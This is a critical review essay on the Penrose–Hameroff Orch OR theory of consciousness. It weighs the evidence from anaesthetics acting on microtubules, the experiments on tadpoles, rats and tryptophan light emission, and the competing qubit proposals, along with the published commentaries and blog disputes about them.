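Hameroff, an anaesthetist, also draws evidence from anaesthetics. They abolish consciousness while much other brain activity continues, so consciousness may arise where they act. They have little in common chemically, but their potency rises with their solubility in substances like olive oil, a pattern known as the Meyer–Overton correlation. This suggests that they act in oily pockets, where weak attractions hold them without any chemical bond. Proteins such as tubulin have these pockets, lined partly with aromatic rings. Hameroff proposes that an anaesthetic in a tubulin pocket disturbs the electrons in nearby rings and so disrupts the quantum states on which consciousness depends.

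There is some evidence that anaesthetics bind to tubulin. Craddock, St. George and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Predictions of Volatile Anesthetic Interactions with the Microtubule Cytoskeleton*, simulated this binding and found many possible sites. One was about half a nanometre from a tryptophan, the amino acid that matters most in Hameroff's mechanism. They also cite old experiments in which air with 2 to 2.8% halothane made single-celled organisms retract spikes built from microtubules. This concentration is around three times the one that keeps surgical patients still.

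But many other proteins have oily pockets too. *Towards Quantum-Chemical Modeling of the Activity of Anesthetic Compounds* (2021) describes the usual view, that anaesthetics act on receptors and ion channels in the neuron's outer membrane. The best-known target is the GABA-A receptor, a channel that, when open, makes a neuron less likely to fire. Propofol and etomidate, two common injected anaesthetics, help it open. Both drugs have much less effect on mice bred with a single altered amino acid in this receptor.

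Supporters of Orch OR reply that no receptor explains every anaesthetic. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* cites a study that found no single receptor or combination of receptors that could fully account for the effects. This is a gap in the receptor account, but it favours microtubules only if all anaesthetics share one target, and they may not. Ketamine acts mainly on a different receptor from propofol and produces a different state, in which patients often dream.

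### Tadpoles and gout

Hameroff and Penrose base their case on an experiment that Emerson and colleagues published in 2013, which they call the "most definitive anesthetic experiment yet performed". The team had found that a fluorescent molecule, 1-aminoanthracene, anaesthetises tadpoles. They made a version that ultraviolet light binds permanently to whatever it is touching. When they shone the light on the forebrains of treated tadpoles, the animals stopped moving and stayed immobile for longer than usual. The team then separated the proteins from the tadpoles' brains and found that one of those bound to the molecule was tubulin.

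In a second test, the team soaked tadpoles for an hour in one of two drugs that stabilise microtubules. The tadpoles then needed significantly more of the anaesthetic to become immobile. This is the stronger result because it links microtubules to behaviour as well as to binding. The team concluded that microtubules are among the functional targets of anthracene anaesthetics, and perhaps of some anaesthetics related to steroid hormones.

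Hameroff and Penrose report that the tadpoles stopped moving "specifically" because the drug bound to microtubules, and elsewhere they write without qualification that anaesthetics act through microtubules. Emerson and colleagues made a narrower claim, which allows for other targets and does not extend to anaesthetics in general. In *A Novel Bifunctional Alkylphenol Anesthetic Allows Characterization of γ-Aminobutyric Acid, Type A* (2016), researchers used much the same technique with a light-activated relative of propofol to study how it binds to GABA-A receptors, its well-known target. This drug also kept tadpoles immobile after the researchers had washed away the unbound drug.

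The mechanism in the tadpole study is also a problem for the theory. Anthracene bound near the site on tubulin where the gout drug colchicine binds, and like colchicine it stopped microtubules from assembling. In 1995 Grush and Churchland had pointed out that gout patients on colchicine stay conscious, and concluded that microtubules can't be essential to consciousness. Penrose and Hameroff replied that colchicine does not get from the blood into the brain, and that neurons do not take apart and rebuild their microtubules. They added that animals do suffer severe cognitive impairment and apparently lose consciousness when colchicine is infused directly into the brain.

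Colchicine does not reach the brain, which is enough to answer the objection about gout. The other two points are hard to reconcile, because a drug that only prevents assembly should do little to microtubules that never need reassembling. If the drug does harm them, neurons lose the tracks along which they move supplies, and any theory of the brain would predict impairment. The same applies to anthracene, because blocking assembly changes the structure of the cell, and the experiment did not measure a quantum state.

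### Six predictions out of twenty

In 1998 Hameroff published twenty testable predictions of the theory. A press release from Elsevier, the journal's publisher, counted six as confirmed and none as refuted in January 2014. Hameroff and Penrose go through all twenty in the review. They do not give a total, but their comments are favourable to these six:

| Prediction | Comment in 2014 | Evidence they cite |
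|---|---|---|
| 2. Psychoactive drugs act through neuronal microtubules | Appears to be the case | Prozac, and anthracene in tadpoles |
| 3. Drugs that stabilise microtubules may help in Alzheimer's disease | Some evidence | A drug then under test |
| 4. Microtubules have coherent gigahertz excitations | Found | Bandyopadhyay's group |
| 8. Microtubules have phases of quantum coherence | "Some striking evidence" | Bandyopadhyay's group |
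| 10. Microtubules emit coherent photons | A positive sign | Bandyopadhyay's group, whose gigahertz excitations "may be interpreted as" photons |
| 14. Gap junctions synchronise neurons | Appears so | Studies of gamma synchrony |

Numbers 2, 3 and 14 could be true of a brain with no quantum computing in it. Gap junctions, for example, synchronise neurons by letting ordinary electric current pass between them. Numbers 4, 8 and 10 do concern quantum effects, but they all depend on the resonance work of one laboratory.

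The count of zero refutations is also generous. Predictions 11 to 13 concerned the protective actin gel, which Hameroff and Penrose had set aside as moot. Prediction 9 was that microtubules in cortical dendrites mostly have the "A" arrangement, in which each half of a tubulin sits beside the opposite half of its neighbour, but microtubules from mouse brain mostly have the other arrangement. Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge this evidence but call the situation unclear, and suggest that the A arrangement may be rare or temporary. They also concede that nobody has found gap junctions between neurons and glia, the brain's supporting cells, although the heading above predictions 14 to 16 implies that they exist. They describe the remaining predictions as untested, unclear or very hard to test.

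### Light in microtubules

Since 2014 the most direct work on quantum effects in microtubules has used light. Tryptophan absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits part of it, and each tubulin contains eight tryptophans. When many molecules share one excitation, they can release it faster than a single molecule would, an effect called superradiance. In *Ultraviolet superradiance from mega-networks of tryptophan in biological architectures* (2023), Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues calculated that networks of up to 100,000 tryptophans in microtubule structures should have states that emit hundreds to thousands of times faster than one tryptophan. Heat removes most of this advantage. At room temperature, increasing the number of tryptophans in a bundle of microtubules from 10,000 to 100,000 raised the predicted light output by only about 1%.

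They tested the prediction by measuring what percentage of absorbed photons came out again:

| Sample | Light at 280 nanometres | Light at 295 nanometres |
|---|---|---|
| Tryptophan in water | 12.4 ± 1.1 | 11.4 ± 1.1 |
| Tubulin | 10.6 ± 0.6 | 10.9 ± 1.3 |
| Microtubules | 17.6 ± 2.1 | 14.7 ± 1.6 |

Microtubules were brighter than separate tubulins, as predicted. The difference was less than twice the combined uncertainty in the 295-nanometre measurement, which is the cleaner one because only tryptophan absorbs light at that wavelength. Tubulin was dimmer than free tryptophan, although the model predicted it would be brighter. Babcock and colleagues infer superradiance from the brightness of microtubules because they had no reason to expect that assembly would reduce the energy lost in ways other than emitting light.

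If Babcock and colleagues are right, the superradiance they report is a quantum effect in warm microtubules. Such an effect is much easier with ultraviolet light, because an ultraviolet photon carries more than 160 times the thermal energy, while a megahertz quantum carries only a tiny fraction of the thermal energy. But tryptophan's fluorescence fades within nanoseconds, and superradiance shortens it further. A single excitation shared among the electrons of many tryptophans also moves very little mass, and in Orch OR displaced mass causes the collapse. Babcock and colleagues suggest other uses for the effect, such as signalling or protecting cells from ultraviolet damage.

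In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Kalra, Benny and colleagues, including Hameroff and Penrose, measured how far the energy travels. They added a dye that takes energy from tryptophan and calculated the distance from how much the tryptophan's glow weakened. The energy moved 6.6 nanometres on average. The distance fell to 5.6 nanometres with etomidate and to 5.8 nanometres with isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas.

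These distances are shorter than a single tubulin, which is about 8 nanometres long, but the theory needs one quantum state to span billions of tubulins. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026), a paper sympathetic to quantum accounts, the team attributed the reduction to changes in how the surrounding material screens electric forces. This is an ordinary effect of placing a foreign molecule in a protein.

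The doses do not fit the idea that reduced energy transfer causes unconsciousness either. Kalra and colleagues used both anaesthetics at 50 micromolar and found similar reductions, 15% and 12%. Etomidate is roughly a hundred times as potent as isoflurane in animals, so it should have had a much larger effect. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (2026), a critical review, treats a match between damping and potency as a central test of Orch OR, and reports that only computer modelling has shown such a match so far.

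Hameroff also describes an experiment at the University of Central Florida on delayed luminescence. After a pulse of blue light, tubulin re-emitted half the light over hundreds of milliseconds, and microtubules took more than a second. Etomidate and isoflurane shortened the delay, but a related drug that prevents seizures without causing anaesthesia did not. That drug is a good control, and the delays are long enough to be relevant to brain activity. But the delay measures how long energy stays stored, and energy can stay stored without lasting coherence, as it does for hours in glow-in-the-dark paint.

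Hameroff says the theory would be effectively falsified if microtubules had no quantum effects, or if anaesthetics failed to dampen those effects. The first condition was always unlikely to be met, because any protein with tryptophan fluoresces and all fluorescence is a quantum process.

### Rats, mice and surgical patients

Michael Wiest's laboratory at Wellesley College extended the tadpole experiment to a mammal and a common anaesthetic. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly anaesthetised eight male rats with 4% isoflurane, before and after injecting them with epothilone B, a microtubule-stabilising drug that reaches the brain. They timed how long each rat took to lose the ability to right itself when turned on its back. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the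 drug. After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose this ability (95% confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), and the time increased in seven of the eight.

All the sessions with epothilone came after the sessions without it, so the rats could have grown used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that this tolerance could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. But four control rats that never received epothilone also slowed by 69 seconds between their early and late sessions, though over a longer series. When the team left out eight extreme values, all from after the injection, the confidence interval for the drug's effect dropped to 13 to 43 seconds, nearly all of which tolerance could explain. A second group given only dummy injections on the same schedule would have settled whether tolerance caused the delay.

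Other laboratories have since added to the evidence. In *Conscious active inference II* (2025), Wiest writes that a study in mice "dramatically confirmed" that drugs acting on microtubules interact with isoflurane, and *Quantum theories of consciousness* mentions a follow-up that broadly replicated the rat result. Wiest also cites a study of surgical patients who had received taxanes, cancer drugs that stabilise microtubules. According to Khan and colleagues, these patients' blood pressure rose more at the first incision and they needed more opioids, but no more anaesthetic. Taxanes mostly stay out of the brain, so this is weak evidence about consciousness.

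Wiest takes the animal results as support for a quantum theory of consciousness. The results make it more likely that microtubules have some part in anaesthesia, but none of these experiments measured a quantum state, and stabilising a microtubule affects much else in a neuron. *An allosteric propofol-binding site in kinesin disrupts kinesin-mediated processive movement on microtubules* (2018) describes one non-quantum alternative. Propofol binds to kinesin, a motor protein that carries cargo along microtubules, and interrupts its movement.

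## The commentaries and the authors' replies

None of these experiments identifies what in a tubulin holds the quantum information. Reimers and colleagues, most of them chemists, built their commentary around this gap. They wrote that nobody can take a model of Orch OR seriously without three things:

1. a precise description of the qubit's quantum states;
2. a mechanism that entangles these states, and an account of which property of the qubit the cell measures;
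3. a way to keep the states coherent for as long as the theory requires.

Reimers and colleagues reason that everything else in the theory has to act through the qubit. In the theory, gravity collapses a superposition of particular states, at a speed that depends on how differently those states distribute mass. An electrical resonance or an anaesthetic matters only if it changes those states. Until someone specifies those states, they argue, the measurements from Bandyopadhyay's group have no connection to the theory.

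### A protein that changes shape

In the 1990s version, each tubulin could take two shapes or be in a superposition of both. Reimers and colleagues thought this had been a reasonable idea to test. It tied the movement of electrons to a vibration of the protein, and physicists were considering qubits of that kind for quantum computers. A change of shape also moves a lot of mass, which gravity can act on, and alters the microtubule in a way the cell can respond to.

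They tested the idea in two papers in 2009 and rejected it. One paper argued that tubulin changes shape through an irreversible chemical reaction, not by vibrating back and forth between two positions. In this reaction, tubulin splits GTP, a small molecule that stores energy. The energy escapes as heat, which leaves a record of the protein's shape in the surroundings and so destroys coherence.

The other paper dealt with Fröhlich condensation, which was supposed to keep the qubits coherent. In 1968 the physicist Herbert Fröhlich considered a set of vibrations that exchange energy with each other and with warm surroundings. According to his equations, if an outside source pumps in energy fast enough, the energy collects in the vibration with the lowest frequency. This resembles Bose–Einstein condensation, in which very cold atoms settle into one shared quantum state. Reimers and colleagues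 found that energy could collect in this way while the condensate stayed "extremely incoherent". Even the non-quantum effects were insignificant unless parts of the system, in surroundings at room temperature, were hotter than 500 kelvin (about 230 °C), which proteins in a living cell would not survive.

In a conference abstract from the same year, *The Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness is Not Biologically Feasible*, Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues concluded that no biologically feasible reworking of the proposal could produce a quantum processor. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their complaint in 2014 that the new qubits are too vague to assess. Their work counted against the shape-changing qubit and Fröhlich's mechanism, but it could not rule out candidates that nobody had yet described.

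Hameroff denies that the theory ever depended on large changes in tubulin's shape. Long replies under his name appear below Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness*, a critical 2015 blog article by the physicist Francisco Villatoro. According to these replies, the flexing tubulins in early illustrations were misleading cartoons, and all the calculations assumed displacements the size of an atomic nucleus. That is true of the 2002 coherence calculation by Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński. But the text of the early papers also described tubulin as switching between two shapes, and the 2014 review credits "recent" publications with reducing the change to femtometres. Critics could only test what the authors had published. McQueen later called Orch OR "a work in progress", which helps explain why its authors and critics so often disagree about what the theory includes.

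The smaller displacement avoids the objection about GTP, because nuclei can shift by femtometres without a chemical reaction. The objection to Fröhlich condensation still applies, because Hameroff and Penrose still list Fröhlich's pumping among the ways microtubules might protect their quantum states, and say that the mechanism they propose in tubulin is very similar to his.

### Electric dipoles and spins

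The review offers three replacements for the shape-changing qubit: electric dipoles, electron spins and nuclear spins.

An electric dipole is a separation of positive and negative charge. A symmetrical molecule has no dipole on average, but at any instant its electrons may be slightly to one side. This brief dipole induces a matching one in a neighbouring molecule, and the two attract each other. Physicists call the attraction the London force. If μ is the dipole and angle brackets stand for an average, then

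⟨μ⟩ = 0 but ⟨μ²⟩ > 0

Reimers and colleagues objected that the London-force dipoles "are fluctuations, not states", whereas a qubit needs two distinguishable states. They are right about the London force itself, which attracts two molecules while the pair stays in its single lowest-energy state. That state includes dipoles in every direction. The fluctuations also reverse within about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, too fast for a heavy nucleus to follow, but the review's count of tubulins depends on nuclei that shift along with the electrons.

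The proposed distance is also too long for the rings. Hameroff and Penrose attribute the shift of the nuclei to electrons that move one nanometre within aromatic rings, but tryptophan's double ring, the largest in any protein, is only a little over half a nanometre long. To travel a nanometre, an electron would have to jump to another ring and leave a positive charge behind. That usually takes several electronvolts, about a hundred times the thermal energy or more.

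Hameroff and Penrose reply that the dipoles act collectively. Tubulin contains 32 aromatic rings, most of them within one or two nanometres of each other, and they propose that the dipoles in neighbouring rings line up. Strongly coupled dipoles can have two lasting states, with all of them pointing one way or all pointing the other, as in ferroelectric materials. The objection about fluctuations would not apply to these states. But London forces alone do not produce this lasting alignment, and Hameroff and Penrose give no energies to show that it occurs in tubulin's rings.

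Hameroff and Penrose seem undecided about electric dipoles. On a single page they introduce magnetic dipoles "as an alternative" and then say they "now favor" them. The magnetic dipoles would come from spin, the built-in angular momentum that makes an electron a tiny magnet. Spin is a better candidate in some ways, because an electron's spin has two well-defined states and nearby electric charges disturb it only weakly. Hameroff and Penrose also cite a 2003 experiment by Ouyang and Awschalom in which spin passed through carbon rings more efficiently as the temperature rose. But the electrons in an ordinary aromatic ring are paired, and their opposite spins cancel. A spin qubit would need an unpaired electron, and Hameroff and Penrose do not suggest where one would come from.

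The review's account of nuclear spins has a similar gap. Reimers and colleagues point out that it does not say which nuclei are involved. The choice matters because carbon-12, about 99% of natural carbon, has no spin. Hydrogen and nitrogen nuclei have spin, but the review's gravitational calculation uses carbon.

Reimers and colleagues put the usual coherence times for processes with moving electrons at 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds. They compare this range with the 25 milliseconds required by the older scheme, but not with the 10⁻⁷ seconds required by the beat proposal. Even that is over 3,000 times longer than the top of their range. They add that the short times have "consequences for all proposed qubits", but this claim is too broad for nuclear spins. In large, rigid protein structures, the spins of hydrogen nuclei stay in phase for roughly ten microseconds, a hundred times longer than the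 beat proposal requires. However, those spins act independently and do not share one entangled state.

Spins pose a difficulty because a spin can flip without moving anything. Hameroff and Penrose concede that the effect of spin on the position of nuclei "is less clear", but later they write as though both kinds of dipole shift nuclei by femtometres.

| Candidate qubit | Two distinct states? | Typical coherence time | Difference in position of mass |
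|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of tubulin (1990s) | Yes | None, if the switch is a chemical reaction | Large |
| Electric dipoles | Only if rows of rings stay polarised | 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds | A few femtometres, on the authors' estimate |
| Electron spins | Yes, given unpaired electrons | Up to about 10⁻⁶ seconds in organic molecules | No known shift |
| Nuclear spins | Yes, in hydrogen or nitrogen | About 10⁻⁵ seconds in rigid proteins | No known shift |

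This trade-off arises because moving charges disturb the molecules around them, which destroys coherence, while spins hardly affect their surroundings. Spins therefore stay coherent longer, but for much the same reason they move almost no mass for gravity to act on. Orch OR requires a qubit that moves enough mass to collapse and stays coherent until it does, and none of the candidates has been shown to do both.

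### Spiral pathways and the lattice

Hameroff and Penrose locate the qubit in a whole pathway through the microtubule, not in a single tubulin. In computer models, the aromatic rings line up along grooves that appear to continue into neighbouring tubulins and form spirals around the tube. The dipoles along a spiral all point one way in one state and the opposite way in the other, and the qubit is a superposition of these two states.

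According to Mapping Ignorance's account of Hameroff and Penrose's separate *Reply to criticism of the 'Orch OR qubit'*, the spirals entered the theory in 2002, after electron crystallography had revealed the structure of tubulin. Reimers and colleagues had written that Hameroff and Penrose listed the new candidates "in an effort to perpetuate their model". The spirals can't have been a response to the 2009 criticism, because they predate it, but the review itself presents the spins as new.

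Hameroff called the spirals "topological dipole qubits" in *Quantum mathematical cognition requires quantum brain biology* (2013). A topological quantum computer would store information in the overall pattern of a system, so that a local disturbance could neither reveal nor change it. The spirals lack this protection because the direction of a single dipole reveals the direction of the whole spiral, so a stray molecule that responds to one dipole can destroy the entire superposition. Longer spirals have more places where this can happen. In the blog replies, Hameroff conceded that the qubit is "not topological in the strict sense, but geometric".

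The spirals also depend on how the tubulins fit together. Each 8-nanometre tubulin has an alpha half and a beta half. In the A-lattice, which Hameroff and Penrose prefer for its symmetry, alpha sits beside beta in the next strand, and each strand is offset from its neighbour by about 4.9 nanometres. A path that goes once around the 13 strands therefore climbs 64 nanometres, exactly eight tubulins, and continues without a break. A path that slopes the other way drops 3.1 nanometres per strand and ends 40 nanometres lower, a drop of exactly five tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose call these the "8-start" and "5-start" pathways because eight or five parallel spirals are needed to cover the tube.

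In the B-lattice, alpha sits beside alpha, and each strand is offset from the next by only 0.9 nanometres. Over 13 strands, the offset adds up to 12 nanometres, or one and a half tubulins, so a spiral that starts at alpha arrives at beta. A B-lattice microtubule with 13 strands therefore has a seam along its length where alpha meets beta, and every spiral crosses it once per turn. Most microtubules from mouse brain are of this type. Dipoles could perhaps still line up across a seam, but the review describes the qubit only for unbroken A-lattice pathways.

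The authors partly met the demand for a description of the qubit. They specified where the dipoles should lie and which two patterns should combine, but they did not choose among electric dipoles, electron spins and nuclear spins. These differ so much in energy and lifetime that a calculation for one is of little use for the others.

Hameroff and Penrose did not meet the demand about entanglement. They propose that quantum states spread from neuron to neuron by tunnelling through gap junctions, or perhaps without them, but they describe no force that would entangle one spiral with the next. Their discussion of linked spins begins "If such correlated spin chains make physical sense". They also leave open which property the cell measures. Up and down might refer to directions along the tube, "or else some other choice of alignment might be appropriate". The demand for coherence also remains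 unmet. The beat proposal shortens the time required, but no experiment has shown any of the candidates lasting that long as a shared state in a microtubule.

Reimers and colleagues also accused the review of violating the basic principles of good scientific practice. This is too harsh, because Hameroff and Penrose openly state that they have changed their candidate for the qubit, and scientists are supposed to revise a theory when it has problems. The more serious problem is that the new candidates, unlike the 1990s qubit, are not yet defined precisely enough to fail a test.

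### The other commentaries

The other seven commentaries take up fifteen pages in total, and Hameroff and Penrose respond to them together in *Reply to seven commentaries on "Consciousness in the universe"*. Ghosh, Sahu and Bandyopadhyay wrote one of the seven, *Evidence of massive global synchronization and the consciousness*. They support the theory, but their judgement is not independent because they produced the microtubule measurements on which the review relies.

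Villatoro, in Mapping Ignorance, cites this commentary for a comparison of coherence times in microtubules with and without water in their core. He thought the difference was so small that it was probably a systematic error. The reply under Hameroff's name is that coherence arises in the microtubule wall, not the water: "we disagree with Bandyopadhyay's interpretation but not his results".

The results also raise a difficulty for Hameroff's view. If the resonances come from quantum states in the microtubule's wall, he has to explain why they disappear when the microtubule loses its water. Drying might distort the protein, for example, but then the experiment cannot show which part of the microtubule produces the resonances.

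Another commentary, *How to conciliate Popper with Cartesius* (2014), appeared online on 10 September 2013, three weeks after the review. Its title refers to Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, and Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances.

### Press and blogs

In a January 2014 press release, the publisher said the evidence "clearly supports" Orch OR. Hameroff and Penrose are more cautious in the review, where they write that "it is perhaps best not to be dogmatic" about how the theory applies to the brain. They also expect the real mechanisms of consciousness to differ "in many important respects" from any they could propose at the time.

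Villatoro's article, at the other extreme, compared the evidence for Orch OR to that for homeopathy and said that experimental results from Reimers and colleagues had refuted the original ideas. Hameroff correctly replied that they had not done so. Reimers and colleagues had analysed equations and other laboratories' findings, but had not measured coherence in a microtubule.

The two also argued about computability. Villatoro cited David Deutsch's 1985 proof that a quantum computer can compute only what an ordinary computer can, given enough time. Hameroff doubted this and pointed to Shor's algorithm, a fast quantum method for factoring numbers, and to Google's experiments with a quantum machine. Both examples concern speed rather than what can be computed, so they do not contradict the proof. The proof does not refute Orch OR either, because it assumes standard quantum mechanics, while Penrose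 places the non-computable step in the collapse that ends the quantum computation.

Villatoro accused Hameroff and Penrose of changing their theory to escape the evidence, then called for "a new and mature version". Hameroff reasonably asked which he wanted. Some of Hameroff's other replies were abusive, and he later apologised for being rude. A quantum biologist in the same discussion said the field's regular workshops covered photosynthesis, magnetic sensing and smell but not Orch OR. Hameroff answered that a Google workshop about five years earlier had included it.

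Hameroff also conceded that the microtubule resonances "could be either quantum or classical". He based the quantum case instead on the findings that a whole microtubule conducts better than a single tubulin and that its conductance does not depend on temperature.

Neither finding requires a quantum state that spans the microtubule. A whole microtubule may conduct better than a single tubulin because it has a water core. Conductance that stays the same as the temperature changes is evidence against charges that need heat to hop. It is compatible with quantum tunnelling, but electrons can tunnel over short distances in ordinary proteins without putting the whole structure into a single quantum state.
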